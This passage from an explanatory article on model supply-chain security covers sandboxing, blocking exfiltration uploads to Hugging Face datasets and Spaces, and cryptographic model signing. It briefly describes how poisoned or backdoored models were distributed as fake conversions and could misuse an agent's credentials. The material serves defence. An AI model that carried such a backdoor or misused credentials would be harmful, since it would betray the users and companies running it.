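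Isolation means loading the model in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys and can reach only the network addresses it needs. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads from servers to Hugging Face, but its suggested rule covers only model repositories. The js-logger-pack attackers sent stolen files to a dataset, so a company should also block uploads to datasets and Spaces. Isolation is hardest to maintain for AI agents, because an agent that reads e-mail or changes code needs credentials that a poisoned model could misuse.

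#### Signed models

A publisher signs a model by calculating the fingerprint of every file, putting the fingerprints in a list and signing the list with a secret key. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a single byte. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

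Signing would defeat attackers who reuse abandoned account names, because they wouldn't have the old owner's key. It would also expose a file that an attacker used a stolen write token to replace, if the signing key was stored separately from the token.

A valid signature shows who signed a file but not whether the file is safe. Mir2k could have signed both of its models. Users also have to know which key to expect, and that is easy for a large company's model but hard for a stranger's. Anyone who converts a model for home computers creates new files that the original developer's signature doesn't cover. Many of the poisoned uploads of 2026 posed as such conversions, so signatures would help least with the type of upload criminals have used most.
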